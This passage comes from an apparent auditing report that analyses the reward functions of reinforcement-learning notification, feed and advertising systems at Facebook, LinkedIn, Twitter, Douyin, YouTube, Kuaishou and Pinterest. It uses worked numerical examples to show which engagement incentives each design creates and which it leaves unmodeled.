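|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Horizon | Interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each message | Unpublished | A controller that tunes the sending threshold |
| LinkedIn, 2022 | Visits plus predicted clicks, minus a penalty for each message | Fixed in clock time, length unpublished | Guardrail metrics |
| LinkedIn, 2025 | Visits, predicted clicks and a volume penalty, kept separate | A fixed number of later decisions, number unpublished | Click rate as a guardrail metric |
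| Twitter, 2022 | Notifications opened | Several days, discount factor unpublished | A daily limit for each type of user |
| Douyin, 2026 | The user's first return in the period, minus a weighted penalty for turning push off | To the end of the period, such as a day | Short fixed pauses and a filtering model |

### Facebook kept the old system's volume

Horizon's policy converts the gap between its Q-values for sending and dropping a message into a number from 0 to 1 and compares that number with a threshold:

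send if 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)) ≥ threshold, where gap = Q(send) − Q(drop)

When the policy estimates that sending and dropping a message are equally good, the gap is zero, which gives 0.5. With the threshold at 0.5, the policy would send exactly the messages that it estimates are better sent than dropped. But a controller moves the threshold to keep the policy sending about as often as its predecessor. If the predecessor sent more than the new policy would at 0.5, the controller lowers the threshold. At 0.48, the policy sends messages even when it estimates that dropping them would be better by up to 0.08.

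The penalty for each message therefore has little influence on the total number of notifications sent. Doubling it would lower every gap by roughly the same amount, and the controller would lower the threshold to compensate. To find out why Facebook sent as many notifications as it did, an auditor would have to ask about the older system.

The policy retrains every day on data from the people it sends messages to, with some random actions mixed in. In a live test, its results matched the old system's at first, then surpassed them over the following days. Gauci and colleagues attribute the improvement to the retraining, which corrects bad estimates for actions that the old system rarely took. The published chart can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the policy was gradually changing test users' habits, which would produce the same curve.

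A second Horizon policy sends notifications to people who manage Facebook pages. Earlier models had made these administrators more active but lowered the click rate. The new policy learns from several weeks of data, so it can identify administrators who will stay active in the long run if Facebook keeps notifying them. Long-term activity is a stated aim of this policy, as it was of the scheduler. Daily, weekly and monthly metrics improved without a loss of quality, but Gauci and colleagues give no effect sizes for either policy.

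### LinkedIn rewards visits that no message caused

The reward in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* has three terms:

reward = a × visits before the next decision + b × predicted chance of a click − c × messages sent

The first term counts every visit between one decision and the next, whether or not a message caused it, so the policy can earn it even after holding a message. Q-learning mostly avoids crediting a notification for a visit that was coming anyway, because that visit adds the same amount to both Q-values and cancels out when the policy compares them. Such visits still add noise. When the engineers trained on predicted visits instead of actual ones, sessions rose by 0.35% and volume fell by 1.44%.

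The click term has no such protection, because a message that LinkedIn doesn't send can't get a click. Suppose a user has a 70% chance of visiting without a message and 71% with one, and a 30% chance of clicking on it. With invented weights of 1 for a visit, 0.2 for a click and 0.05 for the penalty, and leaving later effects aside, sending raises the expected reward by 0.01 + 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.02. Without the click term, sending would lower it by 0.04. So the policy has an incentive to notify users who would have visited anyway, because their clicks add to its reward. LinkedIn's engineers want clicks as a sign that users are satisfied, but they don't mention this way of getting them, so the incentive is unmodeled for now.

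The training method turned out to matter as much as the reward. *Conservative Q-learning* adds a term to the training that pushes down the Q-values of actions that are rare in the logs, because a policy trained only on logs tends to overestimate them. LinkedIn tested the system with and without this term, in each case against its previous system, which used predictions and a tuned threshold:

| Change against the previous system | Without the conservative term | With it |
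|---|---|---|
| Notifications | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |
| Sessions | Not significant | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |

Both versions planned ahead, but one sent more messages and the other sent fewer. An auditor therefore can't tell from the reward formula alone whether volume will rise or fall. Volume also depends on the weights. In offline trials, the policies sent more messages as the engineers raised the weight on predicted visits.

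The paper mentions disabling notifications as one way users respond and as an example of a guardrail. But the reward has no term for disabling them, and the published results don't include it.

### LinkedIn's newer system asks for a good outcome

The 2025 system, which Ocejo and colleagues describe, doesn't compare Q-values. It uses a *Decision Transformer*, a model that treats a user's history as a sequence and predicts the next action in it. The method is called *return-to-go conditioning*, and it works as follows:

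1. For each decision in the logs, add up the discounted rewards that followed. This total is the *return-to-go*.
2. Train the model to predict which action the older policy took, given the state, the recent history and the return-to-go.
3. When a new decision comes up, give the model a high return-to-go as a target. The model then picks the action that tended to come before such a result.

LinkedIn's model also estimates which returns are realistic for the user at that moment, because an impossible target would produce erratic behaviour. The system then sets its target at roughly the 70th percentile of those returns, which is good but not exceptional.

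Visits that no message caused do more harm to the newer method than to Q-learning. Suppose that a visit follows 60% of the time after sending a message and 50% of the time after holding one back. Ignoring penalties, Q-learning would send. The newer method estimates how often the older policy had sent a message in the cases where a visit followed. If the older policy sent messages half the time, the figure is 55%, and the model leans towards sending. If it sent them only 20% of the time, the figure is 23%, and the model leans towards holding, although sending works just as well as before. The older policy's sending rate has this much influence because so many visits would have happened anyway. Ocejo and colleagues accept that the method has no formal guarantee of finding the best policy, but they value it because it trains reliably.

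The auditor also has to fill in the extraction form differently. The system keeps the three rewards separate, so there are no fixed weights to record. Staff steer it by choosing a percentile for each reward, which can differ between groups of users. In a series of live tests, setting a higher percentile for clicks raised the click rate. The percentiles in use are therefore the first thing to request.

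The actions have also changed, and the system can now send a message as a push notification, send it as a badge on the app's icon, or not send it. If a badge alone brings people back, the policy can now use that effect directly.

Compared with the 2022 policy, sessions rose by 0.72% and volume fell by 1.68%, with no significant change in the click rate. Each test lasted a week. The new system also uses more than ten times as many features as the old one, whose method became unstable when engineers added more. The gain may therefore come as much from better information as from the new method.

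### Twitter manages streaks of opened and ignored messages

Twitter published the clearest account of how a system predicts people's reactions. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets the reward to 1 for each notification a user opens, discounts later opens, and includes no penalty for sending. A one-step policy would therefore send every message, because each has some chance of being opened if sent and none otherwise. If the reward included LinkedIn's penalty for each message, even a one-step policy would withhold those least likely to be opened.

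The reward also doesn't count unprompted visits to Twitter, so a policy trained on it earns more reward if people wait for a notification instead of coming on their own. O'Brien and colleagues concede that notification opens are not the true goal, and judged the system in live tests by daily active users and other metrics.

To give the policy a reason to hold notifications, the engineers modelled how earlier notifications affect whether a user opens later ones. A user's *streak* is the number of notifications in a row that the user has opened (positive) or ignored (negative). Ignoring one notification after opening three takes the streak from 3 to −1, while holding a notification leaves it unchanged. The engineers measured each user's usual open rate in the first half of a log. In the second half, they measured how far the open rate rose or fell at each streak, for each of six types of user.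 They then multiplied the predicted chance of an open by the resulting factor.

The published factors appear only in a chart with a scale from 0 to 400%, so the values in this example are invented. In it, one user has opened the last three messages and another has ignored the last five.

| Factor | Opened the last three | Ignored the last five |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 200% | 50% |
| After opening the next message | 210% | 150% |
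| After ignoring the next message | 80% | 45% |

The message at hand has a 4% chance of an open before the factor applies. One more message will follow, with a 10% chance, and gamma is 0.9. For the first user, the chance of an open now is 8%:

- Sending is worth 0.08 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.21) + 0.92 × 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.161.
- Holding is worth 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.180.

The policy holds the message to protect the streak. For the second user, the chance of an open is 2%:

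- Sending is worth 0.02 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.15) + 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.062.
- Holding is worth 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

The policy sends the weak message to the user who has been ignoring Twitter but not to the keen reader, because the model predicts little further loss if the first user ignores it and a large gain if they open it. If the factor fell more steeply, so that a sixth ignored message cut it to 20%, the policy would hold the message for both users. But the engineers made the factor fall steadily as ignored messages pile up, and it can't fall below zero, so at some point one more ignored message barely lowers it.

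The streak may not cause the change in open rates. Someone who reads notifications only at weekends would produce the same pattern. The logs couldn't settle this, so the engineers added a setting, κ (kappa), for the share of the pattern that they believed was causal:

adjusted factor = 1 + κ × (factor − 1)

In the example, κ changes the lowest chance of an open, before the factor applies, at which the policy sends:

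| κ | Opened the last three | Ignored the last five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always sends | Always sends |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.8% |

Twitter tested several values on real users for 33 days and compared them with an older rule, which sent a message if its predicted chance of being opened passed a threshold. The column for total opens shows the change in messages multiplied by the change in open rate.

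| Policy | Daily limit | Messages | Open rate | Total opens | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | Unchanged | +16.8% | −12.0% | +2.8% | +0.41% |
| Send everything | Raised by 2 | +25.0% | −15.5% | +5.6% | +0.50% |
| Planning, κ = 0.2 | Raised by 2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +1.7% | +0.20% |
| Planning, κ = 0.4 | Unchanged | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.5% | −0.34% |
| Planning, κ = 0.6 | Raised by 1 | −12.7% | +14.7% | +0.2% | −0.22% |

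O'Brien and colleagues consider κ = 0.2 the best version because it improved every metric while sending fewer messages. That is reasonable if extra messages bother users. But the reward is opens, and over these 33 days sending every message led to more opens than any planning policy. Perhaps the harm from sending every message takes longer than a month to appear, or streaks matter less than they do in the model. The share of users who kept notifications on didn't change significantly under any policy, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

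Disabling enters Twitter's system through the daily limit. Twitter's *A hybrid approach to personalize notification volume* explains that for some users the company picks the limit with the highest score, using models trained on two months of behaviour:

score = expected logins + α × chance that the user still accepts notifications

If α is 10, raising the limit to gain half a login is worthwhile unless it increases the chance of opting out by more than five percentage points. The engineers chose a long window because some people respond well to many notifications at first but later become desensitised. The models had too little data on users who rarely open the app, so Twitter set those users' limits by group after live trials.

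It is unclear whether the company, now called X, still uses the planning policy. *Notifications Recommendations*, X's public description of the system, covers ranking and quality filters but doesn't mention a planning policy.

### Douyin hurries before the day ends

Douyin's policy gets no reward for further visits once a user has returned in the period, so it has no incentive to send that user more notifications. If a regular user has not yet returned, its incentive to send one soon grows as the period goes on.

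Zhang and colleagues found that, among users who are normally very active but haven't yet opened the app, the increase in the share of messages the system approves grows through the day and peaks in the evening. Among users who are rarely active, the change turns negative in the evening. They conclude that sending a notification at night to the first group has substantial value, whereas the second group is unlikely to open the app whatever the system does.

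A regular user who hasn't opened Douyin by ten at night may be busy, asleep or taking a day off. If the period ends at midnight, the system can still earn the day's reward by bringing that person back in the next two hours. Each day counts separately, so it earns this reward even if the user would have opened the app at eight the next morning. Increasing active days is a stated aim, but Zhang and colleagues don't discuss days off. The fixed rules they describe are pauses lasting minutes, with no limit on messages at night. The incentive to prevent a day off is therefore unmodeled, unless another document describes a limit on night messages.

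Douyin's short horizon also creates the opposite incentive to that of Facebook's scheduler, which could gain by sending repeated messages to an inactive user. Douyin's system gets no reward for a message sent today if the user doesn't return until next week. Its filtering model discards 79% of potential messages to inactive users and 67% of those to very active users.

The filter that Zhang and colleagues call a safeguard is not fully independent, because they trained it to imitate the model that makes the sending decision. It will therefore tend to repeat that model's mistakes. The part of the system that plans the next decision also receives no reward when the filter blocks a message, so it has learned to choose times that the filter accepts. The share of messages that pass rose by 12.3%, and the engineers believe this was the main source of the gain in active days.

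Like LinkedIn's newer system, Douyin's planner works from a target return. Setting the target to 0 instead of 1 makes the planned wait about 1.8 times as long. The target also controls how soon the system considers another message, so an auditor should ask how Douyin sets it.

The engineers also mention *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on its reward, or on an estimate of it, without achieving what the designers wanted. They found that adding a *critic*, a model that estimates the value of each action, could improve the planner but made it prone to reward hacking when the data were noisy. They left the critic out of the planner and kept it in the part that decides whether to send. They are describing errors in the system's own estimates, not manipulation of users, and the paper doesn't describe what the hacking looked like.

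In a 14-day test against Douyin's older system, users were active on 0.2843% more days, and 1.9089% fewer people turned off push notifications. The share of messages that arrived within 20 minutes of the previous one fell by 36%, and the median gap between messages grew by 26%.

| Pushes per day | Change in the share of users |
|---|---|
| None | −4.06% |
| 1 to 20 | +20.31% |
| 21 to 30 | −6.87% |
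| More than 30 | −9.30% |

These are relative changes, so for every 100 people who used to get more than 30 pushes a day, about 91 still do. If the four groups cover all users, the gain in the second row has to equal the losses in the others. This is possible only if the group in that row held between 17% and 31% of users before the change, an estimate the engineers don't give. At least two thirds of users must then have received either no pushes or more than 20 a day.

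### Whether planning ahead reduces messages

The designers argue that a policy that accounts for users' future fatigue will send fewer notifications, and their results mostly support this. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a tuned threshold with reinforcement learning in another part of LinkedIn's system, notifications fell by 3.49% while sessions rose by 0.30%. Users also unfollowed 4.37% fewer notifications, which the engineers attributed mainly to the lower volume. Both of LinkedIn's later systems cut volume again, and Douyin reduced the heaviest sending.

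Most of these tests changed several things at once. LinkedIn's two later systems subtract a penalty for volume, which would reduce messages even without planning, and the new policies often had better data or a different training method. Twitter's experiment isolates the effect of planning better because setting κ to 0 turns the planning policy into the one-step policy. With the daily limit unchanged, the policy with κ at 0.4 sent 26% fewer messages and had about 0.7% fewer daily active users than the policy that sent everything.

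A company that cares most about daily active users may not accept that trade. *Is now a good time?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a later poster on the same system, added a tuned version that applied the policy only to the types of user for whom it worked well. This version sent 17.95% more messages than the old rule and had a 13.22% lower open rate. Daily active users rose by 2.3%, which the poster presents as a substantial gain in long-term engagement. That rise is more than four times as large as any other change in daily active users in the experiment, so an auditor should check it against the logs. If it is right, the planning policy that did best on the company's main metric also sent far more messages than the old rule.

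Meta's one-step model for Instagram also cut notification volume substantially, even though it doesn't plan ahead. Planning gives a system an incentive to hold messages back, but whether it does so depends on the weights, the training method and the metric used to pick the winner.

### Users who are annoyed but never turn notifications off

Many people who dislike notifications never change their settings. Each design treats them differently.

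Douyin's system incurs almost no penalty for annoying users who leave notifications on. For example, if a push adds 0.02 to the chance that a user becomes active today and the penalty weight is 1, the system holds the push for a user with a 3% chance of turning notifications off in response. It sends the same push to someone who never changes the settings, however annoyed that person is. If the model can distinguish these users by their past behaviour, the one who tolerates more gets more messages. The 1.9% fall in disabling doesn't measure annoyance in this group, because the metric counts only people who revoke permission.

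At Twitter, an annoyed user who ignores messages builds up a negative streak. The policy takes this streak into account, but in the worked example it responds by approving weaker messages. Holding a message back leaves the streak unchanged. In this model, people recover from fatigue only by opening a notification, so the policy can't learn that a quiet week might restore their interest. The daily limit is the main protection, and its score counts everyone who still accepts notifications as equally content.

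LinkedIn's penalty for each message helps these users more. If they stop clicking and visiting in response to notifications, the expected reward from a message falls below the penalty, and a well-trained policy sends fewer. The reward for a message that irritates people but still brings them back continues to exceed the penalty. The newer system may also be slow to detect a gradual change. Its sequence model uses four past decisions, and LinkedIn deletes stored records after 14 days, although other inputs such as past visit rates may cover a longer period.

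Facebook's Horizon policy is also likely to send fewer messages to people who stop responding, since each message carries a penalty. But its controller keeps the total number of messages steady, so the messages these people no longer get will mostly go to other people.

A company could respond to users' annoyance before they change their notification settings. Meta said in 2025 that it planned to do this on Instagram, with penalties that grow as a user's notifications become more frequent or more closely spaced. The evidence needed to check such a system may already exist. X, for example, records when users dismiss notifications. An auditor with access to such logs could identify users who dismissed or ignored most of their notifications for a month without turning them off, then count how many they received the next month.

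## Audit feeds that optimise watching and returning

A notification can bring someone back to an app, but the feed determines what they see and how long they stay. Companies train feeds mainly on how long people watch and how soon they return. YouTube's best-known design focuses on watch time, while one of Kuaishou's focuses on how soon users return.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

On YouTube, many programs called *candidate generators* each nominate a short list of videos to recommend, and a separate model ranks the nominees. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one generator that Google trained with reinforcement learning. The generator could affect which videos reached the ranking model but not their final order.

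The state is a running summary of what the user has watched, along with the page, the device and the time. The engineers left out recommendations that the user ignored because they assumed people rarely notice them. The policy therefore can't distinguish someone who has ignored recommendations on a topic ten times from someone who has never been shown any.

The training method, REINFORCE, makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The engineers added two corrections:

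- The logs come from other recommenders, so each logged choice counts more if the new policy would make it more often. If the new policy would pick a video three times as often, the example counts three times. The engineers cap this factor at about 20.
- The policy nominates many videos at once, so the *top-K correction* multiplies each update by K × (1 − p)^(K − 1), where p is the probability of picking the video in a single draw and K is 16. At a p of 1% the factor is 13.8. At 30% the video is almost certain to appear somewhere in 16 draws, so the factor drops to 0.08 and training shifts towards other videos.

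The immediate reward reflects several user activities, which the engineers don't list, and is zero if the user doesn't click the video. The policy gets credit for rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours. As an invented example, suppose the reward is minutes watched. A user watches one video for ten minutes and then leaves. Another video holds them for four minutes but leads to 30 more minutes of viewing. Ignoring the discount, the policy gets a reward of 10 for the first video and 34 for the second, so it has an incentive to nominate videos that start long sessions.

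Longer viewing is close to a stated aim, since Chen and colleagues use clicks and watch time as signs of satisfaction. The window's cut-off creates a less obvious incentive to keep people watching late at night. If someone starts watching at 10 p.m., everything they watch until at least 2 a.m. counts, but if they are too tired to watch the next evening, the lost viewing falls outside the window. The engineers don't discuss late viewing, and Rawat notes that they report no explicit guardrails for safety, quality or diversity. The incentive is therefore unmodeled, unless another document describes a limit in the ranking model or elsewhere.

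In live tests, the top-K correction raised viewing time by 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. The first correction had raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53% with no significant change in viewing time, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of "more enjoyment". If a rise in either number can count as success, the outer loop can favour quite different changes in behaviour. The tests also compared versions with the same reward, so we can't tell whether crediting later viewing helped.

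### What Google has published since

*Δ-OPE* (2024) cites two Google follow-ups, one on models of how users respond (2021) and one on a different training method (2022). *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a later model that covers the ranking stage, which the original policy didn't control. Google launched this model on YouTube's watch page, then on the home page and Shorts.

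The model estimates what each video adds compared with the user leaving the page. Earlier work usually assumed that leaving was worth nothing, but someone who leaves the watch page may return through search or the home page. For a single objective, the ranking score is:

score = chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × (future reward after a click − future reward after leaving)

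Both chances apply when the user looks at that video in the list. An invented example shows how the value of leaving can change the order:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of leaving | 10% | 5% |
| Future reward after a click | 12 | 9 |
| Score if leaving is worth 0 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Score if leaving is worth 8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Video B is better at keeping people on the page, but it adds little to what they would have watched anyway. Video A ranks first when the system also counts the value of leaving. Counting that value weakens the incentive to hold people on one page, though the system is still rewarded for extra viewing across YouTube.

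The reward is "user satisfaction on watches". Wu and colleagues refer to another paper for this metric and don't publish the discount factor. An auditor can work out how the system values leaving a page, but needs the other paper, and probably Google's help, to learn what counts as satisfaction. The first version raised Google's long-term satisfaction metric by 0.21%, and adding the estimate of when people leave raised it by another 0.66%.

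Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), most of them at AI VK in Moscow, extend the REINFORCE method in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*. YouTube's method corrected only for the current choice, while theirs corrects for up to ten choices in a row. On a public music dataset, their recommender achieved a higher estimated reward than ordinary prediction models, but they haven't yet tested it on live users. They also observe that two deployed recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to match a ranking model's output instead of optimising long-term reward.

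Matveev and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a like plus 0.1 times the share of the track that the user plays, with a discount factor of 0.9 per track. An episode is an unbroken run of recommended tracks, so it ends when the user searches for a song. Without any likes, 20 recommended tracks played in full give a discounted return of 0.88, whereas five give 0.41. The policy therefore has an incentive to delay the user's own searches, although delaying one by 15 tracks adds less than half the reward of one immediate like. The incentive follows from how the data is divided into episodes, and the paper doesn't mention it.

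### Kuaishou's reward for coming back

Kuaishou's retention system, RLUR, ranks videos using other models' predictions of eight kinds of response: watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, shares, comments and visits to the creator's page. At each request, the policy sets a weight from 0 to 4 for each kind of response, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. The state includes the user's age, gender and location, and their responses over the past three requests. Cai and colleagues trained separate policies for highly active and less active users.

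The stated objective is to minimise the total discounted time between sessions, measured from the last request of one session to the first request of the next. The engineers say this amounts to getting people to open the app more often, which they regard as directly linked to retention.

They compared the system with an older method of searching for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, the gains had reached these levels:

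| Metric | Change |
|---|---|
| App opens | +0.45% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Users returning the next day | +0.053% |
| Users returning on the seventh day | +0.063% |

App opens rose more than twice as much as daily users. If Kuaishou counted both across everyone in each test group, opens per active user rose by about 0.25%, so some of the extra opens came from people opening the app more often on days when they already used it. They may have found more to watch or spread the same viewing over more visits. Session length or daily viewing time would help to distinguish the two, but Cai and colleagues don't report either for this test.

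### Splitting one visit into two

The objective gives the policy a reason to spread viewing over more visits. Consider a user who watches for 60 minutes once a day, leaving a gap of 23 hours. With a gamma of 0.95 per session, the total cost is

23 + 0.95 × 23 + 0.95² × 23 + … = 23 / (1 − 0.95) = 460

Now suppose the user instead has two ten-minute sessions a day, separated by gaps of 2 hours and 21.67 hours. The cost is

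(2 + 0.95 × 21.67) / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 232

The cost is half as high for the second user, who opens the app on the same days as the first but watches for 20 minutes a day instead of 60. The effective horizon of 20 sessions also shrinks from 20 days to 10. If the objective added up time away over 30 calendar days, the order would reverse, with 690 hours for the first user and 710 for the second.

The cost also depends on how the company defines a session. If the first user took a five-minute break halfway through the hour, and the app counted it as leaving and returning, the cost would fall from 460 to 224 with no change in viewing. An auditor should ask how long someone has to be away before a new session starts.

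The policy can influence these patterns only through its eight weights. It might favour videos that satisfy people quickly. It might also favour videos that attract comments, if replies later draw the commenter back. Frequent opening is a stated aim, but Cai and colleagues don't discuss whether visits could become shorter and more frequent without anyone using the app on more days, so the incentive to split sessions is unmodeled.

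### Dividing by a predicted return time

The deployed reward differs from the stated objective. To reduce noise, the engineers divide each gap by a prediction:

cost = actual gap / predicted gap, limited to between 0 and 3

predicted gap = (1 − chance of returning within T) × T

60% of returns happen within a gap of length T, and a separate model predicts the chance that a user returns within T. Suppose T is 12 hours and the model gives the once-a-day user a 10% chance of returning within that time. The predicted gap is 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 hours, so each actual gap of 23 hours gets a penalty of 23 / 10.8 = 2.13, and the discounted total is 43.

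If the user switches to two short sessions and the model's predictions don't change, the total falls by half, to 21. Once the model predicts a 90% chance of a quick return after the first session of the day, the total is 37, so splitting lowers it by only about 14%. A model that predicted every gap perfectly would remove the benefit of splitting altogether, because each gap would add 1 to the total whatever its length. The division therefore weakens the incentive only to the extent that the predictions keep up with people's habits.

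It may also create an incentive to influence the prediction. Suppose a user will return in eight hours whatever happens. After a lively session, the model might predict a 50% chance of return within 12 hours, so the predicted gap is 6 hours and the penalty is 1.33. After a dull session, it might predict a 30% chance, so the predicted gap is 8.4 hours and the penalty is 0.95. The policy is therefore penalised less for the dull session, even though the user returns at the same time.

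Whether the policy can do this depends on the inputs to the prediction model, which the engineers don't list. Through its ranking weights, the policy can affect inputs such as what the user watched or liked during the session, but not fixed facts such as age. The auditor needs the list of inputs and the retraining schedule, and should mark the incentive "unmodeled if the inputs include recent behaviour".

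The limit of 3 hides differences between long absences and can also hide differences between short ones. With T at 12 hours, a very active user with a 99% chance of returning within that time has a predicted gap of seven minutes. Any break longer than 22 minutes reaches the limit, unless the engineers set a minimum prediction that they don't mention.

### What the watch-time term offsets

The policy also earns an immediate reward equal to the seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. Taken literally, this formula values a comment the same as one more second of viewing. The engineers include this reward because the policy receives the penalty for a gap between visits only when the user returns, which slows learning, and because they found the immediate reward to be correlated with that gap. They also add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

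This table compares four patterns of use, on the stated objective and with the simplifying assumption that watch time has the same discount per session:

| Daily pattern | Minutes watched | Cost of gaps | Watch-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 60-minute session | 60 | 460 | 72,000 |
| The same hour with a five-minute break | 60 | 224 | 36,000 |
| Two 10-minute sessions, two hours apart | 20 | 232 | 12,000 |
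| Two 60-minute sessions, two hours apart | 120 | 215 | 72,000 |

The watch-time term discourages replacing one long session with short ones, because doing so cuts the reward from 72,000 to 12,000. But the fourth pattern, in which the user watches for two hours a day, has the lowest cost and ties for the highest reward. Watch time reduces the incentive to split sessions but adds one to lengthen them, so the combination favours more total use.

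We can't tell from the documents which term dominates. The engineers give both a weight of 1.0, but watch time is measured in seconds, while the penalty for gaps is a ratio no greater than 3. Without rescaling, watch time would far outweigh the penalty, and a system described as optimising retention would mostly optimise viewing. The auditor should ask how Kuaishou scales the two terms.

Cai and colleagues write that retention reflects satisfaction. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites research that contradicts this as a general rule, since people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Any of these would shorten the gaps between visits, just as satisfaction does.

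### Constraints on watch time

Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, describe another Kuaishou design, which maximises watch time within a session while trying to preserve shares, downloads and comments. They prioritise watch time because companies compete for people's limited attention, whereas a user can comment on several platforms, so the other responses could be "sacrificed mildly". Kuaishou has fully launched the design.

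Training has two stages. The engineers first train a separate policy for each of the other responses. They then train the main policy to increase watch time without moving too far from those policies. With only one such policy, the best main policy picks each video with a probability proportional to

probability under the other policy × e^(watch-time advantage / λ)

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the constraint. Suppose a policy trained for shares picks video A 80% of the time and video B 20%, and B has a watch-time advantage of 1 over A. With λ at 1, the main policy picks B 40% of the time. With λ at 0.25, it picks B 93% of the time. A constraint that exists on paper may therefore have little effect, so the auditor needs the value of λ for each response.

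The original problem also sets minimums for total shares, downloads and comments. The training method only keeps the policies similar, which doesn't guarantee that the totals meet those minimums. All three totals are also measures of engagement. The constraint weakens the incentive to show videos that people watch passively, but it preserves the incentive to provoke comments, including angry ones. It also doesn't protect users who regret the time they spent.

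YouTube's newer ranking model regularly uses videos that the system promoted at random to adjust the weights of its secondary objectives, so that the ranking score stays correlated with each one. The extraction form should therefore list the minimum correlations instead of fixed weights. Wu and colleagues don't name the secondary objectives, so an outsider can't tell whether any of them protects users.

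### Surveys and other signs of satisfaction

Some companies now ask users directly whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes a deployed Kuaishou system that shows users the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" with the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. The system trains its ranking model on the answers alongside users' ordinary behaviour. The answers function partly as a reward because they help determine which videos the model learns to rank higher, although the system isn't a policy that plans ahead.

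Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar move beyond likes and watch time. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that Meta has viewers rate how closely a video fits their interests, choosing one of five levels. *Retentive Relevance*, by other Meta researchers (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), proposes surveying people about whether they intend to return.

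Other designs infer satisfaction from behaviour. *SaFRO* (2026), a method for short-video search, gives zero reward if the user rewords the query, which it treats as a failed search. At Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) uses revisits as a sign of long-term retention and reports an improvement in an experiment with 24 million users. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) discusses an audio recommender that combines the chance of a brief listen with a forecast of how strong the user's habit of listening to that item will become.

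Each signal weakens one incentive and adds another. The additions in this table follow from the designs and are not observed behaviour:

| Signal | Incentive it weakens | Incentive it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with a video | Hold attention with videos people dislike | Please the viewers who stay long enough to see the survey |
| Match with interests | Show eye-catching videos on unrelated topics | Stick to interests that people already recognise |
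| Intention to return | Show videos that people enjoy but wouldn't come back for | Leave people wanting the next instalment |
| No rewording of a search | Let people search again and again | Distract people whose search has failed |
| Revisits | Show posts that people use only once | Give people reasons to reopen the same material |
| Listening habit | Suggest items that people try and drop | Build habits, whether or not people want them |

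The wording of a survey question determines much of what the system is rewarded for. Someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that a betting video matches their interests. A viewer could also be satisfied with each of 60 short videos and still regret the hour spent watching them. Li and colleagues chose their question to capture the viewer's immediate experience of the current video, so the answers leave out regret about the whole session.

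The survey results also depend on who answers. Kuaishou shows the survey on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of surveys get a response, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. The survey also appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who leave sooner don't see it.

Suppose 60 of 100 viewers leave one video within five seconds, and 90% of the other 40 are satisfied. All 100 stay for a second video, and 75% are satisfied. With equal response rates, the first video scores higher in the survey, 90% to 75%, although the first satisfied only 36 people and the second satisfied 75. The behavioural part of the training should partly correct this, because so many people left the first video early. Training on surveys alone would remove that correction.

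The training procedure can also reintroduce an incentive for engagement. *SaFRO* gives more weight to searches followed by more clicks and long plays, because it treats these as stronger evidence of satisfaction. A search that quickly answers a question and lets the person leave would then count for less. *RecoMind* (2025) has "user satisfaction" in its title but reports improvements in within-session metrics, so an auditor should record the metric itself rather than its label.

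In Kuaishou's seven-day test of the survey system, satisfied responses rose by 0.5% to 0.9% across two parts of the app, and dissatisfied responses fell by 0.7% to 1.1%. Watch time rose by about 0.5%. Li and colleagues interpret this as lasting value to users, but a week is too short to show that. The test also doesn't show whether Kuaishou would launch a version that made people more satisfied but less inclined to watch. If the company launches only versions that raise both satisfaction and watch time, its launch decisions still reward watching, however much weight the ranking model gives to surveys.

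## Audit advertising: ranking weights, bids and payments to viewers

An advertising system spends the money of a third party, the advertiser. The platform wants revenue, the advertiser wants to gain customers at a profit, and the user wants ads that are useful or at least not a nuisance. One ad can serve all three, but a reward can also rise because one party gains at another's expense. The auditor should therefore write down whose interest each reward term measures, then look for interests that no term measures.

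### Pinterest's ranking weights

For each request, Pinterest's ad-ranking policy sets the weights in the formula that picks the ad:

score = estimated revenue + weighted sum of predicted clicks, long clicks and conversions

The policy also sets a *reserve price*, the minimum estimated revenue an ad needs in order to compete. It then receives a reward for the winning ad, calculated with a similar formula whose weights the engineers have fixed.

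| Reward term | Whose interest it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated revenue, such as predicted chance of a click × bid | The platform's, and loosely the advertiser's, who sets the bid | What the advertiser actually pays and earns |
| Predicted click | The user's, loosely | Accidental clicks |
| Predicted click of more than 30 seconds | The user's and the advertiser's | Whether the visit was worth the time |
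| Predicted conversion | The advertiser's, though the engineers count it as value to the user | Purchases that users regret |

When an advertiser pays only to have an ad seen, the last three weights are zero, so the reward is just the bid and does not measure the user's interest.

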